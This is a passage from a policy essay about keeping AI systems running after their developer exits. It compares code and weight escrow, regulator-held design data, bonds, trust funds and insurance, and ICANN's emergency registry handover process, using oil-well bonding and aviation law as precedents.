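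The promise is useful if Anthropic discontinues a model, since Anthropic can later reverse the withdrawal. It guarantees nothing after the company dissolves, and it doesn't name an outside party to hold the weights. In an insolvency, the estate could sell them. The weights are also only one of the nine items in the table.

Anthropic has since gone further with Claude Opus 3, keeping it available after retirement. The model was retired on January 5, 2026, and was the first to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Anthropic usually shuts old models down entirely but made an exception for Opus 3 because it was popular, and made no similar commitment for future models. Anthropic describes storing weights as cheap, but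 each additional model it keeps available adds roughly the same running cost.

### Updates that make a deposit stale

Companies that sell hosted software often refuse escrow. The Association of Corporate Counsel (ACC) has published arguments for refusing, which are that the service changes too often for a fixed copy of the code to capture it, and that it depends on outside cloud services whose code the company has no authority to supply.

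Automatic daily copying mostly keeps the deposit current, but it doesn't show that each copy works. Weigl and colleagues say the agent should verify the deposit again after every update. If the robot company releases software every two weeks, the agent would have to do this 26 times a year. If the company pays for a full test only every 13 weeks and exits at a random moment, the last tested deposit will be six and a half weeks old on average. A new operator could start from that version and try to add the later changes, which is much better than starting with nothing. Staleness is hardly a problem for a hospital model that changes twice a year.

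### Theft and split keys

According to Baldia, a developer's main worry about releasing code is that the customer will misuse it or fail to keep it secure. The escrow agent is also a target, because a thief who broke into one might get material from many developers at once. Escode, for example, holds code, data and credentials and has more than 9,000 customers, according to TDR Capital (2026), whose funds bought it from NCC Group in May 2026.

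A developer can reduce this risk by encrypting the deposit and splitting the key among several holders so that, for example, any two of three can open it. If a thief has a 2% chance each year of copying a given holder's share, and the holders' risks are independent, the chance of the thief copying at least two of the three shares in a year is about 0.12%, compared with 2% if a single holder kept the whole key.

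Splitting the key can also lock everyone out. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being unable to produce its share when needed. If opening the deposit takes two of three shares and the developer, which held one, has disappeared, both remaining holders must produce theirs, so the chance of failure is nearly 10%, twice that of a single holder. If any two of four shares can open the deposit, the chance of failure after the developer's exit falls to about 0.7%, while the risk of theft rises only to 0.23%. These numbers are invented, and real holders' risks may not be independent, for instance if all of them store their shares with the same cloud company. But the other holders should never need the developer's share to open the deposit.

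Encryption makes a deposit harder to verify, because nobody can test it without decrypting it. For each test, the holders could decrypt it briefly on a computer with no internet connection while the developer watches.

### Releasing a dangerous model

Ordinary escrow gives the material to the customer, which is reasonable for software that steers a delivery robot but not for the most capable models. If a developer closed and every customer with an escrow agreement received the weights of a restricted model like Claude Mythos 5, some recipients could remove the remaining safeguards or lose the weights to thieves, and nobody could recall the copies.

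The agreement could instead allow release only to a vetted operator, which would run the model for all customers without sharing the weights. Somebody would have to check the operator's security, staff and safety filters before the company's exit, because there would be no time afterward. If no operator qualified, the weights would stay in escrow and the service would end. That could seriously harm users who have no substitute, which is a reason to look for an operator early rather than release the weights to anyone who asks.

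### Engineers and computing power

A customer may receive a perfect deposit and still be unable to use it. Morgan Lewis (2014) advises customers to consider whether they have the staff to host and maintain source code, and whether they could switch to another product instead, before they bargain for it. A hospital with two programmers probably can't maintain an image-reading model, and it may not own computers powerful enough to retrain one.

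Releasing the escrowed material to one shared operator works better than releasing it to each customer separately. If 40 hospitals use the same model, they can jointly hire one team to maintain it instead of each having to find the same scarce engineers. Escrow makes this cheaper because the team doesn't have to rebuild the model from scratch, but someone still has to pay for wages and computing power. Without that money, the hospitals would have the code and model weights but no one to maintain the system.

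### A regulator as holder

Escrow protects only customers with enough bargaining power to get it. A pedestrian has no contract with the robot company, and a small shop that buys one used robot is unlikely to get an escrow agreement. A regulator that already holds the design files can release them without a contract, and American aviation law provides a working example.

Under section 44704(a)(5) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may give engineering data about an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance to a person who wants to keep it airworthy or improve it. The FAA can do this without the certificate owner's consent if the certificate has been inactive for at least three years, the agency has searched diligently for the owner or an heir and found neither, and the release will improve safety. The agency can shorten the three years to deal with an unsafe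 condition. It must also keep the data it has on certificates that have been inactive for at least three years.

The rule dates from 2012, according to the FAA's *Request for Information on Current Type Certificate (TC) Holders*, and the agency still uses it. In 2026 the FAA announced that it would declare 765 supplemental certificates held by Century Flight Systems abandoned, and release the data, unless somebody responded by September 15, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Abandons 765 Airplane Certs from Unreachable Century Flight Systems*. Supplemental certificates approve changes to an existing design. PolicyRisk's *FAA Abandons 30 Aviation Certs, Shares Data Freely* describes a similar notice for 30 certificates of another company, with an August deadline.

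The rule would need several changes for AI systems. The robots have only 33 months of useful life left, so a three-year wait would outlast them. The regulator can also easily find the owner when a company is in liquidation, because the owner is the estate, and a buyer with no interest in the old robots could block a release just by answering the letter. A rule for AI should therefore depend on whether anyone is maintaining the system, and allow release within days if nobody is.

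The FAA can release only data it already has, which companies submit when they apply for approval. Most AI regulators receive no weights, code or keys, and the AI Act leaves even the technical documents with the provider. Lawmakers would have to require developers to deposit these materials before the system goes on sale, much as internet registries must already deposit registration data with an outside agent. The regulator would then need to store extremely valuable files securely, and developers might reasonably fear that the government would use them for other purposes.

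The regulator could avoid much of this burden by holding one share of the decryption key while a private agent stored the encrypted files. It could also decide which operators count as vetted. It would still need engineers who could judge whether an operator was competent, and the authority to act before the cloud company deleted anything missing from the deposit.

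## Bonds, trust funds and insurance that pay for duties after an exit

A regulator that has an orphaned system's code and a team able to use it still has to pay the team. *Financial assurance* is money or a guarantee that a company provides in advance to pay for duties it may later be unable to meet. Governments have long required it from companies that drill oil wells, mine coal or run nuclear reactors. In Texas it seems to have stopped many small drillers from abandoning their wells, but the sums have often been far too small to pay for the cleanup.

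### Why a company should pay first

A company is *judgment-proof* if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. The economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a company has too little reason to be careful. If it has $30,000, an accident that makes it liable for $100,000 costs it no more than one that makes it liable for $30,000. Applied to duties that outlast a company, the argument runs:

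1. The duty falls due late, after the company has earned most of what the product will bring in.
2. By then the company may be judgment-proof.
3. Limited liability protects the owners, so nobody can collect the shortfall from them.
4. A company that expects to escape part of the cost of neglect spends too little on preventing it.
5. If the company has to pay or find a guarantor before it sells the product, the money will be there and the company has a reason to keep the cost down.

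Suppose the robot company could spend $200,000 on software that parks its robots safely when they lose contact, and that this would cut the chance of a $10 million accident from 6% to 2%. The software would prevent $400,000 of expected harm, so it is worth building. But a company with $3 million can't lose more than that, so the software cuts its expected loss by only $120,000. The company would build the software only if it had more than $5 million.

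These figures assume strict liability, under which the company pays for accidents however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless, so building the software removes its liability. That is worth 6% of its assets. For a company with $4 million, this comes to $240,000, which is enough to make it build the software. A company with $3 million still wouldn't. Shavell shows that a negligence rule generally gives companies with few assets a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does.

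Such companies also have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the company with $30,000 insured itself for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of its premium would cover losses that it would otherwise never pay. A law could require it to buy the insurance, but the effect on safety depends on what the insurer can check. An insurer that can check for the parking software would charge the robot company about $600,000 without it and $200,000 with it. An insurer that can't check would charge the same either way, so the company would have no reason to build the software. Shavell warns that in that case compulsory insurance could make companies less careful than if they had no insurance.

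Shavell's model is about accidents that may never happen. Old robots will certainly have to be collected, so a regulator has to estimate only the cost of collecting them and how likely the company is to be gone by then.

### How well the argument fits AI companies

When safety duties fall due depends on the product. A company that runs a chatbot pays for monitoring out of monthly subscriptions and may owe its customers little after it exits. A company that sells robots outright is paid at the sale but then owes years of updates. The cost of collecting the robots comes at the very end, like the cost of plugging an oil well.

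Small AI companies often have no money left when they close. Embodied could not offer refunds for Moxie, and Builder.ai's lender had taken most of its cash. "If the money is gone, the money is gone," bankruptcy lawyer Kelli Norfleet said of environmental costs in such cases, as quoted in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026).

A large developer could easily afford to maintain one discontinued product, so the argument is much weaker in its case, at least for ordinary duties. It could still be unable to pay the damages from a catastrophe. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, with no upper limit.

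Limited liability can also protect a rich parent company from the debts of a subsidiary. General Motors stopped funding Cruise, its self-driving taxi business, in late 2024, about a year after California withdrew Cruise's permits. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), GM still uses the technology for driver assistance in its own cars. The case shows that a subsidiary can lose its funding even when its parent is a large company, though GM had business reasons to stop and the case isn't evidence that it was avoiding debts. Shavell suggests making parents or shareholders liable in some cases, which works best if they can control what the subsidiary does.

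A large company can also sell an aging product to a smaller one with fewer assets. Oil companies appear to do this often. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. Wells that change hands produce about as much in later years as other wells, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. The data cover hundreds of thousands of transfers in four states between 1992 and 2023, and a typical well gets a new owner every 13 years, according to the University of Michigan's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks*. Some sales presumably save money because small firms run old wells more cheaply. But a developer with 2,000 aging robots would have a similar incentive to avoid its remaining duties by selling the robots to a company with no assets.

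Companies are least likely to underspend on safety where customers can judge it themselves. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that companies already face market pressure to limit small risks and accidents that harm their own customers. A delivery firm can ask about long-term support before it buys robots, but a pedestrian can't. Trout also points to overconfidence among the founders of young AI companies. A founder who never imagines closing won't save for it, whatever the incentives, which is another reason to collect the money at the start.

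### Five ways to guarantee the money

The table compares the main instruments. A *surety bond* is a third party's promise to pay a regulator or beneficiary if a company does not perform a duty.

| Instrument | Who holds the money | What triggers payment | What happens if the guarantor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | The surety, usually an insurance company | The company doesn't perform the duty | The regulator becomes a creditor of the surety, and the company needs a new bond |
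| Trust fund | An independent trustee | The trustee approves a bill for the work | A new trustee takes over, since the fund isn't the trustee's own property |
| Letter of credit | A bank | The regulator presents the documents named in the letter | The regulator becomes a creditor of the bank |
| Insurance | An insurer | An event that the policy covers | A state guarantee scheme may pay part of the claim |
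| Self-guarantee | Nobody | The company is supposed to pay | There is nothing to collect, because the guarantor is the company itself |

With the first four, the regulator doesn't have to compete with the company's other creditors. In the earlier hypothetical bankruptcy, a council that had paid to clear robots from its pavements would have recovered five cents on the dollar. If there had been a bond, the surety would have owed the council the full sum, up to the bond's limit. The surety could then have claimed the money from the bankrupt company, and would eventually have recovered five cents on the dollar itself.

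Bonds and letters of credit often run for a year at a time, and a surety can decline to renew if it expects trouble. A sensible rule would let the regulator collect the full amount if the company hasn't found a replacement before the old guarantee expires. A trust fund doesn't need to be renewed, but the company has to put up all the cash itself.

Money doesn't supervise robots, so somebody also has to agree to do the work. Texas offers a useful model. According to the Texas Natural Resources Code's *Section 91.104*, a driller can provide a bond, a letter of credit, cash, or an insurance policy on a particular well. The text in Zwiener, in *H.B. No. 3044*, a bill to amend that section, says that the policy must be fully prepaid and must name somebody who agrees to plug the well. A policy for the robots could likewise name an operator that has agreed to take over the control room. (Internet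 registries must provide a guarantee that pays for an emergency operator.)

### What happened when Texas required bonds

Until 2002, many Texas drillers could operate without a bond. A law passed in June 2001 required all of them to post one. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses this change to measure how companies behave when they can no longer avoid their cleanup costs through bankruptcy.

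The rule took effect in March 2002, but each company had to comply only when it next renewed its annual license. The state assigned the renewal months, so companies couldn't choose when they would have to comply, and those with early renewal months were similar in size to those with late ones. Boomhower could therefore compare companies that already needed a bond with similar ones that didn't yet.

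About 10% of companies would have left the industry in a normal year, and the rule raised that by roughly five percentage points. The effect fell almost entirely on small companies. Boomhower's online appendix shows that 28.3% of the smallest fifth left in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, 7.1% left, compared with 7.0% the year before. Small companies that stayed cut their output by about 5% when they became bonded. License renewals in the years before and after had no measurable effect, which suggests that the bond was responsible.

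Before the rule, departing companies left about 16 orphan wells a month, which are wells with nobody responsible left to plug them. Afterward, they left about three a month. Small drillers also broke water-protection rules less often, while the record of large drillers barely changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

The evidence on orphan wells is weaker than the evidence on company exits, because it comes from comparing all departing companies before and after the rule. Other changes in those years, such as rising oil prices, may also have reduced orphan wells. Some companies transferred unplugged wells to other operators, and these transfers jumped in the months around license renewal. A transferred well can still become an orphan later, but that risk was probably smaller than usual here because most of the production moved to larger companies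 with better environmental records.

Sureties helped cause the change. They set premiums according to a driller's finances and safety record, so a company with a bad record had to improve, pay more or leave. A bond can have this effect even if it is too small to pay for the work. A surety needs a record to judge, though. It can look up how many wells a driller has abandoned, but a two-year-old AI company may never have discontinued a product.

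### Bonds that cover a fraction of the cost

The Texas bonds were much less effective at paying for cleanup. They covered one-sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015, and New Mexico's would have covered 18% of the cost of plugging its orphan wells, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). Oil & Gas Watch reports that Texas set its bond amounts in the early 1990s and that plugging a well costs $20,000 to $40,000. Most operators post a single "blanket" bond for all their wells, McFarland writes, so the money available for each well can shrink as a company adds wells.

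Costs also vary too much for a standard amount to fit every site. Resources for the Future's *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells* examined about 2,150 sites in six states. The average cost was roughly $67,000, but nine sites cost more than $1 million each and five cost only $1,000. For 75 to 80% of the few wells with measured methane emissions, the cost exceeded the benefit of stopping the methane. Plugging has other benefits, such as protecting water, and the researchers warn that their data are limited. Still, a regulator shouldn't assume that a duty is worth its cost just because a bond would pay for it.

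When bonds fall short, the public usually pays. *Oil and Gas* (2019), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, identified 89 wells that had become the federal land agency's responsibility in less than two years because operators' bonds were too small. In 2021 the federal government pledged $4.7 billion to help states deal with orphan wells. But Mother Jones (2025) reported that Texas alone had more than 10,000 orphan wells in late 2025.

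States are slowly tightening their rules. A 2025 Texas bill requires the state regulator to start enforcing new rules on inactive wells in September 2027 (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Texas has more than 150,000 of these wells. New Mexico regulators considered requiring higher bonds in 2025, but Emerick (2025), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Douglas Emerick*, questioned whether surety and insurance companies could supply them. If they can't, operators would in effect have to put up the money in cash.

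#### A shared fund

Texas also charges a fee on oil and gas production, which goes into a cleanup fund. In the 2015 fiscal year the fee raised $12.0 million, compared with $3.7 million from companies' bonds and other securities, according to TIPRO (2023), an industry group. The Ohio River Valley Institute's *Filling the Hole Part II* (2025) proposes a pooled national or regional fee, and cites an estimate that decommissioning every existing American well would cost $271 billion.

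A shared fund is cheaper for each company because most of them won't need it. But careful companies pay for careless ones unless the fee reflects each company's risk. The fund can also run out of money if many companies fail together, which is a real possibility for AI startups that depend on the same investors.

### Coal companies' promises and nuclear trust funds

The federal law on surface coal mines lets states accept a company's own guarantee that it will restore the land if the company looks financially strong. Three of the largest American coal producers, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. Wyoming had accepted self-guarantees of about $411 million from Alpha and $486 million from Arch. In the bankruptcies, the state settled for priority claims of $61 million and $75 million, or about 15% of each guarantee.

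Wyoming had little bargaining power, because demanding full outside bonds could have closed mines that employed thousands of people. Arch and Peabody replaced their self-guarantees with outside bonds when they left bankruptcy, so the self-guarantees were never tested. The companies had passed a financial test based on past accounts, and then a fall in demand for coal hurt all of them at once. A large AI developer would presumably pass such a test easily today, but that would be weak evidence of its finances when its products lose their market.

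Owners of American nuclear reactors have to keep decommissioning money in trusts outside their control and report regularly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on whether it is enough. This has worked much better than the coal companies' promises, since a bankrupt owner can't spend the trust on its other debts. The trusts can still lose money on investments, and in 2009, after share prices had collapsed, the commission asked the owners of 18 plants to explain how they would make up shortfalls.

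Nuclear plants run for decades and may take up to 60 years to decommission, so their funds had time to recover from losses. A fund for a robot with three years of useful life doesn't have that time. If the trustee put $5.75 million into shares and they fell by 30%, only $4.03 million would remain, and the robot company might no longer exist to replace the loss. The trustee should keep the money in cash or short-term government debt, even though it will earn less.

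### What the robots would need

The following figures are invented. Looking after the 2,000 robots costs $1.5 million a year, with $1.2 million going to supervision and $300,000 to security fixes, hosting and licenses. Collecting the robots at the end of the third year costs $300 each. Money set aside today earns 3% a year, and each year's costs are due at the end of that year.

| Item | Amount needed today |
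|---|---|
| Three years of care at $1.5 million a year | $4.24 million |
| Collection of 2,000 robots in year three | $0.55 million |
| 20% margin for errors | $0.96 million |
| Total | $5.75 million |

This comes to $2,875 a robot. If the company put the full sum into a trust fund, it would have to add that much to the price of each robot or raise it from investors. If it paid in three equal yearly installments and closed after the first, the fund would hold $1.92 million, enough for about 15 months of care but with nothing left to collect the robots.

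A surety bond can be far cheaper than a trust fund. At a premium of 1 to 3% a year, the company would pay $57,500 to $172,500, or about $29 to $86 a robot. A surety can charge so little only if it rarely has to pay. If the company has a 10% chance each year of closing without a successor, and the surety could recover nothing from it, the surety would need $575,000 a year to break even. It would probably refuse to issue the bond or ask for a large cash deposit as security. The cheapest bonds therefore go to the companies least likely to need them, and a financially weak startup may end up paying almost as much as it would for a trust fund.

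The required amount falls as the robots age. After one year with no new sales, the bond would need to be about $4.12 million, including the margin, to cover two years of care and the collection. The regulator could reduce the bond each year, which would give the company a reason to retire old robots early.

A shared fund would spread the cost. If 20 companies of this size paid in, each would have to contribute $287,500, or about $144 a robot, to cover one failure. If four failed in the same year, the fund would cover a quarter of the cost.

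#### If the estimate is too low

The 20% margin would cover a rise in the yearly cost from $1.5 million to about $1.84 million. If the yearly cost were actually $2.5 million, perhaps because the supplier of the vision model raised its price once the new operator had no alternative, only about $1.03 million would be left after two years. That money would run out roughly five months later, leaving nothing to pay for collecting the 2,000 robots still on the pavements.

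A better design would set aside the $600,000 for collection at the start and forbid spending it on anything else. In the same scenario, care would end about three months sooner, but the operator could afford to remove the robots. If the estimate were so low that the money covered only one-sixth of costs, as the Texas bonds did in 2015, it would last about half a year.

The regulator could instead require only three months of support while deployers find other robots, followed by collection of the old ones. This would cost $975,000, or $1.17 million ($585 a robot) with the margin, about a fifth of the cost of supporting the fleet for three years. Delivery firms would lose machines they had paid for, so they might prefer to pay the difference themselves. A shorter period would be much harder to justify for the patients with brain stimulators, who may have no substitute.

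### California's $5 million rule

A December 2025 text of California's rules requires companies that test self-driving vehicles on public roads to show that they can pay $5 million in court judgments for injury, death or property damage (California DMV, 2025). They can use insurance, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance. Inside Global Tech reports that the rules adopted on April 28, 2026 still require evidence that manufacturers can pay judgments.

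The amount is close to the $5.75 million for the robots, but it pays for something else. If a test vehicle hits a cyclist and the company then closes, the insurance or bond could compensate the cyclist. It wouldn't pay anyone to fix the fault that caused the crash, monitor the other vehicles or tow them away. The amount is also the same whether a company has two vehicles or 500.

This gap matters less for testing than it would for a product on sale, since the company usually controls its vehicles and trained staff. Companies do leave, however, and the number with permits to test with a driver has fallen from a peak of 58 to 36, according to the State Assembly's overview. The gap will matter more if companies sell self-driving cars to private owners who expect years of updates. The California DMV's draft rules for commercial deployment (2025) would require similar proof, again only for damages.

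### Proposals made for AI

Several recent proposals would require AI developers to pay or insure themselves in advance. The money would mainly compensate people for harm or financial loss, and none of the proposals, as proposed, would fund the continuing functions of an orphaned system.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make developers of the most capable models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. A developer that publishes its model's weights would be liable for foreseeable harm for five years after the release. The bill's summary lists no duty to hold insurance or post a bond. Shavell argues that liability alone does little to restrain a company whose assets are small compared with the harm it could cause. If a developer dissolved in the second year, victims would have nobody to sue for the remaining three.

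Trout's 2025 article proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks, which would fill part of that gap. A few major developers would buy it from a specialized insurer, ideally one they own together. The law would bar *pure captives*, which are insurers owned by the company they insure and so come close to self-guarantees. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which may benefit from such a law but did not fund the research.

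Developers that share an insurer have a reason to watch one another, because each would help pay for the others' disasters. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes supervised badly, for instance by underpricing risk to win customers. For orphaned systems, the main benefit would come before the exit, when the insurer could refuse cover to a developer with no escrow deposit, safe state or successor operator. After the exit, nobody would pay the premiums, so the policy would probably lapse while people were still using the model.

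Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes instead that the government insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers. Each developer above a certain scale would pay a fee for every training run, based on how much computing power the run used and how risky a panel of experts considered it. The panel would include the developers, and payments would be designed to reward honest answers. The fees would help fund safety research.

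This plan collects money before a model exists, so the developer's later bankruptcy couldn't undo the payment. But the money would go to disaster victims and researchers, not to engineers who could patch an abandoned model. Trout also concedes that governments couldn't pay the damages from an existential catastrophe either. The article criticizes nuclear plant fees that depended on a plant's maximum power, because operators couldn't lower them by being more careful. A flat charge of $2,875 a robot would have the same weakness, so the regulator should lower it for a company whose robots can park themselves.

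*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) deals with much smaller losses. Its Agentic Risk Standard would hold a customer's payment to an AI agent in escrow until somebody verifies the work. If the agent needs access to the customer's own money, for example to exchange currency, the customer could buy cover from an underwriter, and the agent's provider might have to deposit collateral. The researchers tested the scheme only in a simulation.

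If a provider closed halfway through a job, this arrangement could save the customer's fee and perhaps the money at risk. A business whose agent orders stock would be protected for each purchase separately. But the provider gets its collateral back once a job ends well, so no money accumulates to pay for later updates or for finding and closing the agent's forgotten accounts.

A 2026 proposal for *AI risk bonds* borrows from catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to share the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes. An AI risk bond is an investment, unlike a surety bond. A developer defines a harmful event in advance, and investors put money into escrow. If the event happens, the money compensates victims and the investors lose some or all of it. Otherwise, they get it back with interest. If a safe investment pays 3% a year and investors see a 4% chance of losing everything, they would want a return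 of at least 1.03/0.96 − 1, or about 7.3%. On a $5.75 million bond, the developer would pay about $247,000 a year in extra interest. Independent auditors would assess the developer, so a safer or more open company should pay less.

The proposal's economic model supports this reasoning but assumes that investors can judge the risk from audits. It also leaves each developer to define the event that triggers payment. Investors would demand higher interest if the trigger looked too easy to set off, so a developer might choose an event that almost never happens.

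A developer could use the same freedom to define the event as its own exit without a successor operator, and direct the money to whoever takes over its systems. With a 10% yearly chance of that, investors would want at least 14.4%, and probably more, because the developer's managers would know before them that it was failing. Catastrophe bonds also typically last three to five years, and if the developer closed a month after repaying its investors, the escrow account would be empty. The developer would therefore need to sell a new bond before each old one expired, for as long as anyone used its systems.

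## Handing a system over to a new operator

A *successor operator* is the person or body that takes over an AI system's continuing functions after an exit. Moxie's owners and Fisker's drivers depended on whoever stepped forward. The domain name system has had a more dependable arrangement since 2013, in which ICANN, its coordinator, keeps companies under contract to take over failed registries. These companies use data that the registry had to deposit in advance. Until recently, registries also had to set aside money for the takeover.

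### How a failed registry changes hands

A registry runs a top-level domain, the last part of a web address, such as .com or .wed. The .wed registry keeps the master list of names ending in .wed, and companies called registrars sell those names to the public. If the registry's servers fail for long enough, websites and email addresses under .wed stop working, although most of their owners never dealt with the registry.

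ICANN's *Registry Transition Processes* lists five critical functions that an emergency operator takes over. The table combines that document's deadlines for restoring them with the registry contract's emergency thresholds, which Law Insider's *Emergency Thresholds* reproduces.

| Function | What it does | Emergency threshold | Deadline for the emergency operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name resolution | Tells computers where to find each name | 4 hours' downtime in a week | 4 hours after ICANN's request |
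| Signing | Lets computers check that the answer is genuine | 4 hours' downtime in a week | 4 hours after ICANN's request |
| Registration system | Lets registrars add and change names | 24 hours' downtime in a week | 72 hours after the data arrive |
| Public directory | Publishes registration data for each name | 24 hours' downtime in a week | 24 hours after the data arrive |
| Data escrow | Sends copies of the registry's data to an outside agent | Missing or faulty deposits | 24 hours after the registration system starts |

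ICANN goes on heightened alert when a registry has used up 10% of a threshold, for instance after 24 minutes without name resolution in a week, according to Law Insider. A handover then works like this:

1. The registry has been depositing its data with an escrow agent since shortly after its domain went live. The emergency operators also keep daily copies of the file that shows where each name points.
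2. The registry passes a threshold or asks for help.
3. ICANN chooses one of three standby operators. ICANN's *Emergency Back-end Registry Operator* names them as CIRA in Canada, CNNIC in China and Nominet in Britain.
4. The operator loads the latest copy of the file, and ICANN arranges a change to the root zone, the directory at the top of the system, so that it points to the operator's servers. Every registry agrees to this change in its contract.
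5. The escrow agent releases the rest of the data within 24 hours of a request, and the operator restores the registration system and the directory.
6. The operator freezes the domain. It normally accepts no new names, renewals, transfers or deletions, and it lets no name expire.
7. The old registry fixes its problems, pays the costs and returns, or ICANN looks for a permanent successor.

If the registry doesn't propose a successor, ICANN invites bids for 45 days. It evaluates the highest bidder first and moves down the list until one passes. The failed registry receives the winning bid, less ICANN's costs and unpaid fees. If no qualified company bids, ICANN closes the domain.

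Paying the failed registry gives its owners or creditors a reason to cooperate. But price decides among qualified bidders, so a regulator that copied this rule for delivery robots would have to set demanding qualifications.

A downtime threshold is also legally safer than a release condition based on insolvency, because a server outage is a failure to perform regardless of the company's finances.

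### Rehearsals

ICANN's *Emergency Back-End Registry Operator Agreement* (2019) with CIRA requires the operator to pass an inspection before ICANN can assign it a domain. It also allows ICANN to hold a readiness exercise every year from the second year on.

*EBERO Exercises* (Arias, 2017) reports the results of three live exercises, each with a different operator. ICANN used domains that were about to close and had no customers. The times below run from when each simulated failure reached the emergency threshold.

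| Step | January 2016 | April 2017 | September 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name resolution ready on the new servers | 3 h 46 min | 9 h 11 min | 3 h 59 min |
| Root zone points to the new servers | 8 h 22 min | 29 h 5 min | 7 h 55 min |
| Escrow data available | 31 h 31 min | 67 h 36 min | 38 h 22 min |
| Public directory restored | 49 h 5 min | 70 h 14 min | 133 h 58 min |
| Problems found | 44 | 37 | 20 |

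In the April 2017 exercise, the new operator was ready after about nine hours, but the root zone didn't point to its servers for another 20, so most of the delay was unrelated to the operator's competence. The escrow data took more than 24 hours to arrive in every exercise, although the agents' deadline runs from ICANN's request, which may have come some hours after the threshold was reached. Together, the exercises revealed about a hundred problems in a system with far fewer parts than a robot fleet.

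In 2021, an outside review team asked ICANN to test the whole process at least once a year and publish the results. ICANN's *SSR2 Recommendation 24.1* (2023) treats this as done because the contracts allow yearly exercises and ICANN had already held some. But the results it relies on date from 2016 and 2017, and the right to hold a test doesn't show that the system still works. The reviewers accepted that ICANN shouldn't experiment on domains with customers.

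### The guarantee and its replacement

Each applicant in the round of new domains that opened in 2012 had to guarantee between $18,000 and $300,000 per domain, depending on how many names it expected to manage. ICANN based the amounts on prices from 14 potential emergency operators, according to *ICANN tests emergency registry with dead dot-brand*, a collection of reports from the trade news site Domain Incite. Applicants could provide a bank's letter of credit or put cash in escrow.

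Registries had wanted everyone to pay a flat $50,000 into a shared fund. They argued that individual guarantees would tie up cash that startups needed to stay in business. Trademark owners' groups replied that a shared fund would require financially sound companies to subsidize weak ones and would attract more weak applicants. ICANN kept the individual guarantees.

The guarantee covered three years of emergency operation if the registry's contract ended within five years, one year if it ended in the sixth, and nothing after that. By December 2023 two registries had failed, and ICANN (2023) reported that the guarantee had paid for one. ICANN had to pay for the other from its own budget because the six-year coverage period had passed.

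ICANN then dropped the guarantee for the next round. Application fees now cover any failure in the first six years, and ICANN expected failures to be too rare and cheap to affect the fee. It took applications from April to August 2026 at $227,000 each, according to its *2026 Round GTLD Applicant Guidebook is Published*. This arrangement resembles the shared fund ICANN had turned down and has the same gap, since ICANN would presumably have to pay from its own budget again if a registry failed in its seventh year.

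ICANN's *New gTLD Program Applicant Guidebook* still requires evidence of long-term funding. Some applicants must also show cash equal to $50,000 plus a quarter of the fee for each domain, up to $300,000. For one domain, the total is $106,750. Applicants don't have to set this money aside, so it may be gone by the time the registry fails.

ICANN's *Registry Agreement* (2026), the contract for the new round, gives ICANN more freedom to act early. ICANN can appoint an emergency operator if a registry passes a threshold, if the registry asks for one, or if ICANN has decided to move the domain to a successor. If the domain has no customers, ICANN can take it offline instead.

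### The registries that failed

#### .wed

Atgron, an American company, sold .wed domain names to engaged couples for about $50 a year. It planned to charge $30,000 for renewal after the second year, so that other couples with the same names could use them. Only one registrar agreed to sell the domains.

By late 2017 Atgron had 39 domain names left, and its contract with the company that ran its servers was about to expire. Domain Incite's *Four more gTLDs in emergency measures* reports that Atgron switched off its public directory for a week in the hope of keeping its customers' names working. The outage passed the threshold for an emergency takeover, and Nominet took over in December. Barnley's *WED Placed in Emergency Back-End Registry Operator (EBERO) Program* reposts ICANN's announcement, which mentions the directory failure but no plan behind it.

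Customers probably noticed little except the missing directory and the freeze. Ending the emergency arrangement went much less well. ICANN aims to resolve an emergency within 12 months, according to its *FAQ About Emergency Back-end Registry Operators (EBERO)*, but Atgron contested the end of its contract through mediation and arbitration until October 2020. ICANN announced an auction for 2021, but it had produced no result by July 2024. By then, Nominet had been running .wed for more than six and a half years.

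#### .desi

In 2023 Desi Networks asked to give up .desi, a domain for people with roots in the Indian subcontinent. ICANN placed it in the emergency program to protect nearly 1,900 names and said there had been no technical failure. Nominet took over this domain too. The freeze would have been the main change for customers. ICANN promised to look for a successor, but it is unclear whether it has found one.

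#### .nowruz

The domain .nowruz had about a dozen names. Its registry, Asia Green IT System, relied on another company, CoCCA, to run its servers. Domain Incite reported that CoCCA ended the contract over a breach and began turning services off. The directory outage passed the threshold, and in July 2024 ICANN put .nowruz into the program but left out four other Asia Green domains because they had no customers (ICANN, 2024). It added those four about a week later. Domain Incite expected ICANN to end the registry's contracts.

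These seven domains had fewer than 2,000 names between them, so nobody knows how well the arrangement would work in a large failure. Larger registries also tend to find buyers. Uniregistry, for example, acquired .hiv after the domain's first operator failed.

ICANN doesn't have to act when a registry's outage passes a threshold. The directory for .gdn, which had about 11,000 names, was down long enough to pass it in 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2022. In at least the last two of those years, ICANN sent warnings and gave the registry time to fix the fault. That was reasonable for a directory that few people would miss, but a regulator with the same discretion might wait too long to act on robots with faulty brakes.

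### Would it work for AI systems?

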